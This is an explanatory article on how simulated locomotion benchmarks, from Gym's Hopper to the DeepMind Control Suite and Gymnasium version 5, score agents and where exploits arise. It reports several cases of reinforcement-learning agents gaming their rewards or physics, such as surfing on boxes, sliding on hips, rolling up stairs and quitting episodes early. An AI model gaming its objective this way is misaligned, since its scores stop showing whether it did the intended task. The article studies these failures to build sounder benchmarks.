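# Simulated locomotion benchmarks built to resist exploitation, from the DeepMind Control Suite to GPU-trained legged robots

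## What a simulated locomotion score measures and how it can mislead

A simulated locomotion benchmark is a set of tasks in which a computer program learns to make a simulated body walk, run or hop. Researchers compare learning methods by training each one on the same body in the same simulator and reporting the scores. Since OpenAI released its Gym collection in 2016, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and a few related bodies have been the usual tests. Their scores are easy to produce and compare but harder to interpret, because a program can score well with movements that no animal or robot could use, and researchers can't detect this from the score alone.

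### Agents, rewards and returns

The programs learn by reinforcement learning, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes as learning to maximise a numerical reward through repeated trial and error. At each step the learner, called the agent, receives an observation, which is a list of numbers describing the body. For the Hopper, these eleven numbers are the height and tilt of the torso, the joint angles, the speeds at which all of these change, and the torso's forward speed. The agent responds with an action, here three numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the thigh, leg and foot joints. The simulator then advances time slightly and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.

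An episode is one run from a starting pose to a stop. In the Gym locomotion tasks, an episode normally lasts 1,000 steps. Some tasks also have a termination condition, a rule that ends the episode early, usually because the body has fallen. The score that papers report is the return, the sum of the rewards over one episode.

Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) note in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* that experimenters usually train an agent to maximise a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less, but evaluate it on the plain sum of rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A behaviour that scores poorly over a whole episode can therefore have a fairly high discounted return.

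### The physics engine

A physics engine computes how simulated bodies move and touch. The Gym tasks use one called MuJoCo. An engine works out the forces from the current positions and velocities, then advances the motion by a fixed time step, a few thousandths of a second in these tasks. Each step introduces a small error because it only approximates continuous motion.

The errors can add energy that has no physical source. A weight oscillating on a frictionless spring should keep the same total energy. Euler's method, the simplest stepping rule, multiplies that energy by 1 + (hω)² at every step, where h is the time step and ω is the frequency in radians per second. If the weight oscillates at 10 radians per second, or about 1.6 times a second, and h is 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by 1% a step and nearly triples every second. Halving the step cuts the growth to about 65% a second but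 doubles the computation. MuJoCo's default rule updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position. This removes the steady growth for a simple spring, but no stepping rule is exact for a jointed body that keeps hitting the ground. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), which presents a later set of MuJoCo tasks, describes the choice of time step as a trade-off between stability and speed.

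Contact with the ground is harder still. An engine's contact model is the set of rules it uses to compute forces between touching bodies, and many contact models let the bodies overlap slightly. *Learning to Run challenge* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from a competition to control a simulated human skeleton. Each foot had one invisible sphere at the heel and one at the toes. When a sphere sank into the ground, the engine pushed back with a force that depended on the sphere's depth and speed. The time step matters a great deal under such a rule. If it is a hundredth of a second, a foot that comes down at 5 metres per second travels 5 centimetres per step, so it can be well below the surface before the engine first registers a contact.

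Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures made of blocks, warned in 1994 that bugs that leak energy, and even round-off errors (the tiny inaccuracies of storing numbers with limited digits), "will inevitably be discovered and exploited". Tassa and colleagues quote the remark as "Sims' Law". *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) also points viewers to outtakes in which creatures had found unexpected ways to cheat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes, includes two such cases. Some of Sims's creatures twitched small body parts so that integration errors built up and drove them along. In another simulation, a large time step let a body sink into the ground, and the engine then pushed it upwards. Both cases come from artificial evolution, but reinforcement learning also keeps whatever raises the score, whether that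 is a better gait or an exploited numerical error.

### The Hopper and its thousand points for standing still

Even with perfect physics, a return needs careful reading. The Hopper is a flat figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, and its task is to hop forward. The documentation of the current version, the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, gives the reward for each step as

reward = 1 + v − 0.001 × (a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)

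The 1 is a health bonus, a fixed reward for every step on which the body stays within an allowed height or posture. For the Hopper this means a torso higher than 0.7 metres and tilted by less than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The v is forward velocity in metres per second. The last term is a control cost, which grows with the torques a₁, a₂ and a₃. If the hopper leaves the healthy range, the episode ends. (Before version 5 a bug gave the bonus even on unhealthy steps.)

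Each step covers 0.008 seconds, so a full episode lasts 8 simulated seconds. Suppose a hopper balances on its foot for all 1,000 steps and goes nowhere. It collects 1,000 points in health bonuses and none for velocity. The control cost takes away at most 3 points, because no torque can exceed 1. The return is therefore about 1,000, more than a quarter of the 3,800 that the task lists as its reward threshold. Other imaginary hoppers compare with it as follows, leaving out the control cost:

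| Behaviour | Steps completed | Distance covered | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapses on the spot | 50 | 0 m | 50 |
| Lunges forward at 2 m/s, then falls | 300 | 4.8 m | 900 |
| Stands still | 1,000 | 0 m | 1,000 |
| Hops at 1 m/s throughout | 1,000 | 8 m | 2,000 |
| Hops at 2.8 m/s throughout | 1,000 | 22.4 m | 3,800 |

The hopper that travels nearly five metres scores less than the one that never leaves its starting place. The difference comes from the bonus, which the designers included to encourage the agent to stay up. Without such a bonus, an agent can learn to end the episode early. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) recounts a coworker's anecdote about an agent that received mostly negative rewards while learning to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty, so the agent learned to leave as quickly as it could. But the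 Hopper's bonus also means that an agent can earn a return of 1,000 without travelling anywhere, and a reader who sees only the return cannot tell whether it travelled.

Agents do get stuck near such solutions. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) built an early set of these tasks in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* and named two local optima, staying at the origin and diving forward slowly. A local optimum is a behaviour that any small change makes worse, even though a much better behaviour exists.

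Discounting helps to explain the dive. A hopper that throws itself forward at 2 metres per second and falls after 40 steps would earn an undiscounted return of 120, compared with 1,000 for standing still. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value Duan and colleagues used, the discounted returns are about 99 for the dive and 100 for standing, so the two are nearly equal for the training algorithm.

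A similar problem occurred with the Walker, a two-legged relative of the Hopper. Policies trained with REINFORCE, an early, simple learning method, tended to jump forward and fall over instead of learning a stable gait. REINFORCE averaged a return of about 507. A method that limits how far each update can change the policy averaged about 1,383 with the same discount, so discounting encourages jumping forward and falling but doesn't make it unavoidable. The Walker of Duan and colleagues also had no health bonus, so standing still earned nothing and even a short fall forward was an improvement.

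A health bonus fits only the body its limits were chosen for. *PhySA* (2026), a study of smoother humanoid walking, reused the Gym Humanoid's bonus on the Unitree G1, a smaller robot. The bonus required a height of at least 1.1 metres, but the G1 stands 0.793 metres tall, so it could never earn the bonus and was penalised 10 points on every step, however well it walked. The experimenters fixed this by changing one line of code to scale the limit to the robot's standing height.

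### HalfCheetah on its back

HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves only in a vertical plane. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* gives its reward as forward velocity minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. There is no health bonus, so a cheetah that stands still earns nothing, whereas a Hopper can earn 1,000 points that way. There is also no termination condition, so every episode runs for the full 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, and falling lowers the score only by slowing the cheetah down.

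The reward also has no upper bound, so doubling the speed roughly doubles the return at any speed the simulator permits. The return divided by 1,000 is close to the average speed in metres per second, and one can learn little else from it. *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, an August 2026 paper on automated tuning, still uses the task as a target and records a rise in return from 3,512 to 7,622 through changes such as a larger network and more exploration. Under the standard settings, the higher figure corresponds to an average of about 8 metres per second, but it would be the same whether the cheetah ran on its feet or slid along on some other part of its body.

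Some simulated agents have learned to move on their backs. Plappert and colleagues trained agents on HalfCheetah for a million steps each, using a standard algorithm with four ways of exploring. The first used no random noise, the second and third added noise to the actions, and the fourth added noise to the weights of the policy network. Agents in the first three groups quickly settled on flipping over and "wiggling" forward. Agents with noisy weights began in much the same way but later abandoned this behavior, and their returns were significantly higher.

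Irpan describes another HalfCheetah, trained with a different algorithm, that also travelled on its back, and guesses how it learned to. Through random movements, the agent learned that falling forward earned more reward than standing. Once it was falling consistently, it found that one strong push turned the fall into a flip and earned slightly more. It then ended up upside down in every episode, where learning to squirm forward was easier than learning to get up and run. Nobody checked this sequence against the training record, but it fits what Plappert and colleagues saw.

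Whether the upside-down cheetah counts as an exploit depends on how strictly the word is defined. Irpan uses "reward hacking" only for behaviour that earns more than the intended solution, and the upside-down cheetah earns less than a running one. The reward ranks the two gaits correctly, but the agent failed to find the better one. Still, the designers never intended the behaviour, and the task does nothing to discourage it. A termination condition for landing on the back would have cut those episodes short, as the Hopper's does when it tips over. However, the diving walkers suggest that such a rule creates new local optima around the moment of falling.

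### Where an exploit can arise

An exploit is behaviour that earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It can arise from the physics, the body model, the reward or the evaluation. It helps to distinguish these sources because fixing one does not fix the others. For example, changing the reward will not correct energy errors caused by a poorly chosen time step.

A physics fault is an error in how the engine computes motion or contact. Dharna and colleagues recount a case from a hide-and-seek game that researchers built in MuJoCo. The hiding agents learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle so that it went through the wall, and their opponents could no longer use it to climb in. Fixes include using smaller time steps, changing the contact settings and rechecking the scene's geometry.

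In the same game, the seeking agents learned to stand on a box and "surf" it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the designers let each agent apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground, so an agent on top of a box could move itself and the box together. No real body could do this, but the engine correctly computed the motion of the bodies it was given, so better stepping rules would not have prevented the surfing.

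The Gym runners use idealised body models of this kind. Kidziński and colleagues, who organised the Learning to Run competition, noted that the models have frictionless joints driven directly by torques, and wrote that successful policies typically show "substantial visual artifacts and non-naturalistic gaits". Their evidence was a video, so this is an informed observation rather than a measurement. They suspected that the lack of biologically accurate actuators was one cause, and they built their own task around muscles. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the gaits alone cannot confirm it, because a reward for speed would also favour a fast but odd-looking run on a realistic body.

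A faulty reward leaves out something the designers wanted. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid whose task was to move forward as fast as possible. The experimenters used an algorithm that searches for many different gaits, sorted by how much of the time each foot touches the ground, and they removed the rule that ended an episode when the torso dropped too low. They had assumed that a gait in which neither foot touches the ground was impossible. The humanoid fell over at once and slid along on its hips with its torso and hands in the air, its feet hardly ever touching the floor. The reward for forward speed did not require the humanoid to stay on its feet. The termination rule had enforced that without the experimenters noticing. However, the algorithm was searching for unusual foot contact, so the case shows that the gait is possible, not that an ordinary agent would choose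 it.

The evaluation can mislead even when the simulation and the reward are sound. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) warned in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that results in the field are rarely easy to reproduce, partly because standard benchmark environments are not deterministic. The same method can score well in one set of runs and badly in the next, so a researcher who reports only the better set overstates the method's performance. In early HalfCheetah results from Duan and colleagues, for example, the best method averaged 2,149 over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 703.

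Scores under the same task name may measure different things. The 2,149 is an average over the whole of training, including the early stages when the agent could barely move, in episodes of at most 500 steps and with half the control cost of the current version. Plappert and colleagues instead paused training at regular intervals to test the policy over 20 episodes without noise. Comparing figures from the two papers is therefore a poor way to judge which agent runs better.

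### What later designers changed

Later benchmark designers tried these repairs, often several at once:

- Bounded rewards keep each step's reward within a fixed interval; Tassa and colleagues chose 0 to 1, so no gait can earn more than 1,000 in 1,000 steps.
- Realistic robot models take their masses, joint limits and actuators from a real machine.
- Muscle models replace ideal torques with actuators that respond late and whose force depends on their length and speed.
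- Effort costs subtract reward as muscle activation or energy use grows.
- Penalty terms subtract reward for particular unwanted features of the motion, such as jerky actions.
- Terrain curricula move an agent to harder ground when it succeeds and to easier ground when it fails.
- Success thresholds declare a task solved above a stated return.
- Success rates count the share of trials that meet a yes-or-no condition, such as reaching a target.
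- Tests in a second simulator check whether a gait depends on the quirks of the engine in which the agent learned it.

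## The DeepMind Control Suite: rewards between 0 and 1

Tassa and colleagues at DeepMind released the Control Suite in January 2018 as a set of MuJoCo tasks with a common format for rewards and episodes. Some of its bodies, including a hopper, a walker, a cheetah and a humanoid, resemble the Gym runners. Others are much simpler, such as a pole that the agent has to balance on a moving cart. A later release added a dog with 38 actuators.

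### A common scale for returns

In the main benchmark, the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so every return lies between 0 and 1,000. Tassa and colleagues chose rewards that come close to 1 when the body is doing the task well. A return of 900 therefore means that the body did well for most of the episode, whether it was balancing a pole or walking. Gym returns have no common scale. A return of 3,800 meets the reward threshold for the Hopper but is only half of what a well-tuned HalfCheetah gets. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) notes that a shared limit also makes it easy to combine results from many tasks.

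None of these tasks has a termination condition, so a humanoid that falls over stays in the episode until step 1,000. It loses the reward it would have earned on its feet, but it can start earning again if it gets up. An agent can't end an episode early, as the agent in Irpan's anecdote did by walking out of bounds, and it would gain nothing by doing so because no reward is negative. Tassa and colleagues treat the tasks as continuing indefinitely and use the 1,000 steps only to measure performance. Their software marks the last step as an interruption, so a learning algorithm can still account for the rewards that would have followed.

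Episodes start from random poses, which makes it much harder for an agent to score well by memorising one sequence of torques. The Gym Hopper begins upright with tiny disturbances, but the suite's humanoid begins in mid-air with random joint angles and a random orientation, so it usually lands on the floor and has to get up before it can walk. The cheetah also starts with random joint angles, and the simulator runs for 200 steps before the episode begins so that the body can settle.

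### The tolerance function

Tassa and colleagues built most of the rewards from a single function called tolerance. It converts a measured quantity, such as the height of the head, into a number between 0 and 1. The designer first sets the bounds, the range of values that count as fully satisfactory. Inside the bounds the result is 1. Outside them it falls with the distance d from the nearer bound. The margin m is the distance at which the result has fallen to a chosen number w, called the value at the margin. The designer also picks the shape of the fall. Two common shapes are

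Gaussian: w^((d/m)²)

linear: 1 − (1 − w) × d/m, but never below 0

ManiSkill's modified copy of the function, in *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*, defaults to the Gaussian shape and a w of 0.1. If the margin is zero, the reward is 1 when the quantity is within the bounds and 0 when it is outside them.

For the humanoid's head height, the lower bound is 1.4 metres, there is no upper bound, the margin is 0.35 metres and w is 0.1. The result is 1 at 1.4 metres or higher, 0.56 at 1.225 metres, 0.1 at 1.05 metres and 0.0001 at 0.7 metres.

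Most locomotion tasks combine several such terms. A designer can multiply and average any number of them and the result will still lie between 0 and 1, whereas the sum of just two terms can reach 2. In a product, one term near 0 brings the whole reward close to 0, so the body has to meet all the conditions at once. An average allows a high value for one term to make up for a low value for another.

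The cheetah's reward has only one term, with a lower bound of 10 metres per second, a margin of the same size, a w of 0 and the linear shape. This simplifies to

r = max(0, min(v/10, 1))

where v is forward speed in metres per second. As long as the cheetah never runs backwards or exceeds 10 metres per second, its return is 100 times its average speed. The formula contains nothing about posture, so the upside-down gaits that Plappert and colleagues saw in the Gym version remain possible here.

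### What a humanoid earns for standing still

The humanoid's running task does include posture. In dm_control, the Python package that contains the suite, the reward for each step is

reward = height × upright × effort × (1 + 5 × speed) / 6

Height is the head-height term described above. Upright is 1 while the torso tilts by less than about 26 degrees, and falls to 0.53 when the torso is horizontal and 0 when it is upside down. Effort is 1 when the agent applies no torque and 0.8 when it applies maximum torque at every joint, so even violent movement reduces the reward by at most a fifth. Speed is the horizontal speed of the body's centre of mass divided by 10 metres per second, capped at 1.

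A humanoid that stands still has a speed of 0, so the last factor is 1/6 and it earns about 167 points over a full episode. The table leaves out the effort term and gives approximate returns for other imaginary humanoids that keep up one behaviour for all 1,000 steps.

| Behaviour | Head height | Speed | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies still | 0.2 m | 0 m/s | 0 |
| Slides along on its hips | 0.8 m | 10 m/s | 1 |
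| Runs in a deep crouch | 1.05 m | 10 m/s | 100 |
| Stands still | 1.4 m | 0 m/s | 167 |
| Walks | 1.4 m | 1 m/s | 250 |
| Jogs | 1.4 m | 3 m/s | 417 |
| Runs | 1.4 m | 10 m/s | 1,000 |
| Runs faster still | 1.4 m | 15 m/s | 1,000 |

The hip-sliding humanoid that Dharna and colleagues describe would receive almost no reward here, however fast it moved. The height term serves the same purpose as the termination rule that the experimenters had removed, but it doesn't end the episode.

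A humanoid that stands still receives a sixth of the maximum reward. This resembles the Gym Hopper's health bonus, and it probably helps learning, because a humanoid has to stand before it can run. It is easier to interpret than the Hopper's bonus, however, because anyone who knows the scale can see that 167 out of 1,000 is a poor result in a running task.

The walker's running task also gives about 167 points for standing still. Its posture term is a weighted average in which torso height counts three times as much as uprightness. A walker that somehow slid flat along the ground at the target speed of 8 metres per second would still earn about 126 points, because a horizontal torso counts as half upright. This is less than it would earn by standing still, so the averaging does little harm.

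The reward for the suite's hopping task is stricter. It multiplies a speed term by a height term, so a hopper that stands still gets no reward. The speed term rises from 0 at rest to 1 at 2 metres per second. The height term is 1 when the torso is between 0.6 and 2 metres above the foot and 0 otherwise.

### Using learning agents to look for faults

Tassa and colleagues looked for errors in the physics by running a variety of learning agents against every task. They revised each task until they judged that its physics was stable and could not be exploited, and that at least one agent solved it correctly. They put the tasks that an agent could solve into the main benchmark and the others into an extra set.

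The procedure uses Sims' Law to the designers' advantage, since they can run optimisers on a task before releasing it. Finding an exploit proves that the task has a fault, while finding none is weaker evidence that the task is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on how many agents the testers ran and how capable those agents were.

If one training run in twenty finds a particular exploit, the chance that fifteen runs all miss it is 0.95^15, or about 46%. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), in which DeepMind researchers trained simulated bodies to cross obstacle courses, reports that results for the humanoid varied significantly between random seeds under identical settings, and much more than results for two simpler bodies. The humanoid's results also tended to depend on the algorithm, the way the agent explored and the initial weights of its network.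 A handful of successful runs therefore shows only some of the gaits that a task allows.

More capable agents can also reach states that weaker ones never visit. An agent that can barely stand will not expose an error in how the engine handles fast running. Tassa and colleagues published results for A3C, DDPG and D4PG, which DeepMind researchers developed between 2015 and 2018, and agents have improved a great deal since then. On the dog and humanoid tasks, *WIMLE* (2026) reports a score of 0.069 of the maximum for SAC, a widely used algorithm from 2018, and 0.897 for its own method, both after a million steps. Someone would have to repeat the check with each stronger generation of agents to keep it meaningful.

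An ordinary agent is trained to increase its return, so it has no reason to switch to a faulty gait that earns exactly as much as the intended one. A search for varied gaits, like the one that produced the hip-sliding humanoid, would be more likely to find such faults. People judge whether an agent has solved a task correctly, and they are better at noticing a body that flies through the air than a foot that gains a little energy at every contact.

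### What the upper limit prevents

An upper limit on the reward matters most when a physics error produces an extreme speed. If a contact error threw a cheetah forward at 500 metres per second for 20 steps, those steps would earn 10,000 points under the Gym reward, more than a whole episode of running at 8 metres per second. An agent that could repeat the error would have no reason to learn to run. In the suite, the same 20 steps would earn 20 points, the same as 20 steps of running at 10 metres per second.

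With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit also caps the discounted return at 100, so one step of impossible speed can add at most 1% of that maximum.

Reward saturation, where the reward stops rising above a target, has a related effect. A cheetah already running at 10 metres per second earns no extra reward for going faster, so it has no incentive to reach speeds at which the contact model breaks down. Saturation doesn't give this protection below the target. The humanoid's target is 10 metres per second, close to the average speed of a world-record 100-metre sprint, and an agent far below it can still earn more reward by exploiting a fault in the physics to gain speed.

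An exploit that works at moderate speed on every step still earns the full reward. If a cheetah could draw energy from numerical errors by vibrating its joints, and so slide at a steady 10 metres per second, it would earn 1,000 points. The limit on each step's reward only keeps a rare but enormous error from dominating the return.

### Gaits with the same score

The humanoid's speed term ignores direction, so running backwards or sideways earns as much as running forwards. Tassa and colleagues did this knowingly. They describe backward and sideways running as possible solutions and add that such variety makes local optima easier to study. These gaits are not exploits by the usual definition, since the designers accept them. But a return of 1,000 in humanoid running would show that a body can move at 10 metres per second with its head up, and little about how it does so.

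The reward also leaves the arms free, so anyone who wants a particular gait has to specify it separately. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) trains the suite's humanoid to walk in styles that a user selects. It keeps the reward for moving and adds one term for the pose of the arms, which may be in front of the body, raised or stretched out to the sides, and another for the length of alternate steps.

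MotrixLab, a robot-learning framework, has a more restrictive version of the task. Its *3D Humanoid Robot* multiplies the usual posture, speed and energy terms by five more, which cover the headings of the torso and head, the rotation and levelness of the pelvis, and the height of the feet. The foot-height term begins to fall when a foot rises more than 0.3 metres. Because the terms are multiplied, a strange gait loses reward even when it is fast. The added terms make the scores unsuitable for comparison with the original suite's.

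The clearest reports of odd gaits come from humanoids in related tasks. The 2017 obstacle-course experiments used a simple reward, mainly proportional to forward velocity. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* reports that the humanoid was prone to exploit redundancies in the task, resulting in "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits".

*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) compares its own method, Puppeteer, with TD-MPC2 on a humanoid more detailed than the suite's. TD-MPC2, which learns to predict the consequences of its actions and plans with those predictions, often found gaits that scored well but looked unnatural. Puppeteer walked up a staircase, but TD-MPC2 earned a higher return by rolling up it, which the paper calls reward hacking. Most people who compared recordings found Puppeteer's movements more natural, although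 the two methods earned similar returns on the other tasks.

Rolling up stairs would earn little reward under the suite's own humanoid task, because the head would drop far below 1.4 metres on each turn. But methods with similar returns could still produce gaits that look different, because the suite's reward has no term for naturalness either. Two gaits with the same head height, tilt, effort and speed earn the same reward. Average return is the usual measure for these tasks, but it is not enough to establish whether the humanoids and dogs in recent papers move well.

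### The same name with another reward

Some ports of the suite keep a task's name but change its reward. ManiSkill, a library for simulating robots on graphics processors, has humanoid standing, walking and running tasks that its programmers adapted from dm_control. According to ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, the reward for running is

0.1 × (5 + 1.25 × v − 0.1 × the sum of the squared actions)

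This brings back much of what Tassa and colleagues had left out. The 5 is a health bonus, which gives a humanoid that stands still 500 points over an episode, compared with 167 in the original. The reward for speed has no upper bound and passes 1 per step at 4 metres per second, not counting the action cost. The body starts almost upright, and the episode ends if the torso drops below 0.7 metres or rises above 2 metres. The programmers also turned off all contacts except those between the feet and the floor, reasoning that the episode ends anyway when the body falls.

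ManiSkill's walking task keeps its reward between 0 and 1 but averages the walking term with a constant 1, so standing still is again worth 500 points. The same file contains a version closer to the original, with random starting poses and no bonus, but the programmers have disabled it and noted that it needs more testing. These changes may well make training easier, but a humanoid with a return of 500 may be jogging in the original suite and standing still in ManiSkill. MuJoCo Playground, a later GPU port, also changes the contact settings.

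### Which tasks are still hard

A task is saturated when good methods all score so close to the highest achievable return that their scores no longer distinguish them. Many of the suite's tasks are now saturated. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared six methods on 27 tasks, with a million steps for the dog and humanoid tasks and half a million for the others. The table gives the lowest and highest average return among the six methods for some of these tasks.

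| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole balance | 994 | 999 |
| Walker walk | 925 | 979 |
| Cartpole swingup | 863 | 879 |
| Cheetah run | 686 | 898 |
| Walker run | 620 | 820 |
| Quadruped run | 117 | 940 |
| Hopper hop | 110 | 327 |
| Dog walk | 23 | 931 |
| Dog run | 16 | 545 |
| Humanoid walk | 1 | 673 |
| Humanoid run | 1 | 205 |

The pole-balancing and two-legged walking tasks are saturated. The pole swing-up task probably is too, although no method exceeds 879. The pole starts out hanging down, and the agent earns little until it is upright, so even a perfect agent cannot reach 1,000. Six methods score within 16 points of each other, which suggests that the highest return achievable in practice is just below 900. The hopper's maximum may also be well below 1,000, because the height term in its reward is either 0 or 1, and a hopper that bends its leg to jump may lose the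 whole reward on those steps.

On humanoid running, three of the six methods averaged less than the 167 points that a motionless upright body would score in a full episode. The other three averaged between 182 and 205. A humanoid could score about 208 by staying upright throughout and drifting along at half a metre per second, or by running at 3 metres per second for half the episode and lying on the floor for the rest. The common scale shows that the task was far from solved, but we can't tell from the score alone how a method failed.

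Some methods may score almost nothing because the reward multiplies its terms. While a humanoid lies on the floor, its height term is so close to 0 that no change in speed or effort noticeably changes the reward, so the agent has little to learn from until it happens to raise its head. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports returns that fit this explanation. One algorithm averaged 819 on cheetah running, where any forward movement earns some reward at once, but only 52 on humanoid running. On dog walking it averaged 172 with a standard deviation of 256 over ten repetitions. Since returns cannot be negative, a spread that wide means that a few repetitions did far better than the rest.

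Methods have improved since 2024, particularly on the dog and humanoid tasks. The best result in the comparison in *WIMLE* is 0.897 of the maximum, compared with 0.773 for SimBa. Both figures are interquartile means, averages that leave out the lowest and highest quarters of the results. Lee and colleagues tested SimBa on seven dog and humanoid tasks, and it scored by far the lowest on humanoid running. That task accounts for only about 14% of the results, so an interquartile mean can leave it out entirely. SimBa's plain average over the seven tasks is 706 out of 1,000, while its interquartile mean is 773. A value near 0.9 therefore shows that scores on most of the tasks are close to the maximum, though the score on humanoid running may not be.

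Researchers have chosen tasks according to how well agents score on them. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) uses 28 tasks from the suite. It classes the four dog tasks and three humanoid tasks as hard and the other 21, including cheetah running, as easy. *WarpSAC* (2026) reports only the seven hard tasks from the suite. *FlashSAC* (2026) adds a few small tasks with sparse rewards, such as Cartpole and Pendulum, to test how well an agent explores.

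The suite is harder when an agent sees only camera images instead of exact joint angles and speeds. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *V-Simba*, left out the easiest tasks and trained agents from images on 18 others. In tests of the network's design, the full version averaged 0.467 of the maximum return over those tasks after a million steps. It was competitive with the best earlier methods on the dogs and humanoids, but none of the methods fully solved them.

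## Gymnasium version 5 and MuJoCo Menagerie: repaired rewards and realistic robots

Tassa and colleagues responded to the faults in the Gym tasks by writing new tasks, while the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, repaired the old ones. Version 5 of the MuJoCo tasks arrived with Gymnasium 1.0.0 on 8 October 2024 (Farama Foundation, *Gymnasium Release Notes*, 2026). It corrects several errors in the rewards and one in a simulated body. It also lets users replace the old bodies with models of real robots, so researchers can test whether a realistic body prevents exploits.

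### Version numbers and comparable scores

OpenAI soon replaced the original tasks, version 0, with version 1 to correct configuration errors. Versions 2 and 3 followed in 2018, and version 3 let users adjust the reward and small parts of the robot's body. Version 4 moved the tasks to MuJoCo's own Python package but removed the option to change the body. All of these versions used essentially the same robot models, which the Farama Foundation dates to around 2012 and calls unrealistic compared with actual robots.

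Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gymnasium* that any change to how a task behaves should also raise its version number, so that two scores under the same name come from the same task. The maintainers therefore put the repairs into version 5 and kept version 4 for reproducing older results. They recommend version 5, which Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* describes as having "the least bugs".

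The rule has not always held. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* warns that the humanoid's body changed slightly in Gym 0.21 while the task kept its version number, so results from before and after the change are not comparable.

The installed version of the physics engine could also change a task. The GitHub user pratikac reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that 84 of the 111 numbers in the four-legged Ant's observations were always zero. These numbers were the contact forces, which were zero under MuJoCo 2.0. The Ant's reward subtracts a contact cost calculated from the same forces, so that cost was zero too. "Ant-v2" could therefore mean either of two tasks with different observations and rewards. One person in the discussion argued that comparisons across engine versions were pointless but that comparisons within one version remained valid. Another worried that the engine version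 might change which of two algorithms performed better.

### What version 5 repaired

The table lists the main repairs and the kind of fault each one addressed.

| Task | Before version 5 | In version 5 | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker2D, Ant, Humanoid | Health bonus even on unhealthy steps | Bonus on healthy steps only | Reward |
| Humanoid | Contact cost always 0 in version 4 | Contact cost works again | Reward |
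| Ant | Contact cost off by default in version 4 | Contact cost on by default | Reward |
| Walker2D | Friction of 1.9 on the left foot and 0.9 on the right | 1.9 on both feet | Body model |
| Ant | Logs sometimes gave the contact cost as the control cost | Logs give the right value | Evaluation |

The health-bonus bug can have had little direct effect on reported scores. By default an episode ends on the first unhealthy step, so a body could receive only one undeserved bonus per episode. That bonus was worth 5 points for the Humanoid and 1 point for each of the others, and a body that never fell gained nothing from the bug.

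The fix may matter more during training. An untrained humanoid falls quickly, and the step on which it fell used to earn the same 5-point bonus as every other step. Now the agent loses that bonus as soon as it falls. The Farama Foundation says this speeds up learning, but its announcement gives no figures for returns. Farama also reports that training computation runs 5 to 7% faster on the Ant and two humanoid tasks because version 5 leaves out observations that were always zero.

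Version 5 kept the bonus the same size. A humanoid that stands still for a whole episode gets 5,000 points before penalties, and walking at 1 metre per second adds only 1,250.

Version 4 left the contact cost out of the Ant's reward unless the user switched it on. According to Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, a copy of a GitHub discussion from December 2022, the maintainers did this because agents seemed to do worse when they could observe the contact forces. But the runs with contact forces also subtracted the contact cost, so the maintainers were comparing scores from two different rewards. One maintainer agreed that the original justification was wrong.

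The reward formula limits how much the contact cost can lower the Ant's score. According to Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the task clips each of 78 contact values to between −1 and 1, sums their squares and multiplies the total by 0.0005. The cost therefore can't exceed 0.039 per step, or 39 points in a full episode, while the health bonus is worth up to 1,000.

The clipping also makes the cost a poor measure of hard landings. The Ant weighs about 9 newtons, so each foot carries more than 2 newtons when it stands on all four. That is already above the limit of 1, so a much harder landing adds little to the penalty.

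The Humanoid's contact cost can be far larger, up to a documented cap of 10 per step, which is twice the health bonus. With the default weight, a single force would have to reach about 4,500 newtons to hit the cap. In version 4, the contact cost was zero even for a landing that hard.

The problem with the old walker was that its feet had different friction coefficients, 1.9 on the left and 0.9 on the right. A friction coefficient is the largest sideways force a foot can exert before it slips, divided by the force pressing it down. A foot with a coefficient of 1.9 would hold on a 62-degree slope, while one with 0.9 would start to slip at about 42 degrees. Any limp an agent developed in training may therefore have been a sensible response to the uneven grip. Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* says that the right foot now slides less and needs more force to move. Both feet now have a coefficient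 of 1.9, which makes the right foot less realistic, since rubber on dry concrete has a coefficient of about 1.

### What a Menagerie model contains

Version 5 can load other MuJoCo bodies, including those in MuJoCo Menagerie. MuJoCo's *Model Gallery* describes Menagerie as a collection of high-quality models curated by Google DeepMind. It includes Cassie, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, and the OP3, a small humanoid from Robotis. A robot's model file normally specifies:

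- the mass of each part and its inertia, which determines how much torque it takes to make the part rotate faster;
- the range of angles each joint can reach;
- the gain of each actuator, meaning how strongly it responds to a command, and the largest force or torque it can produce;
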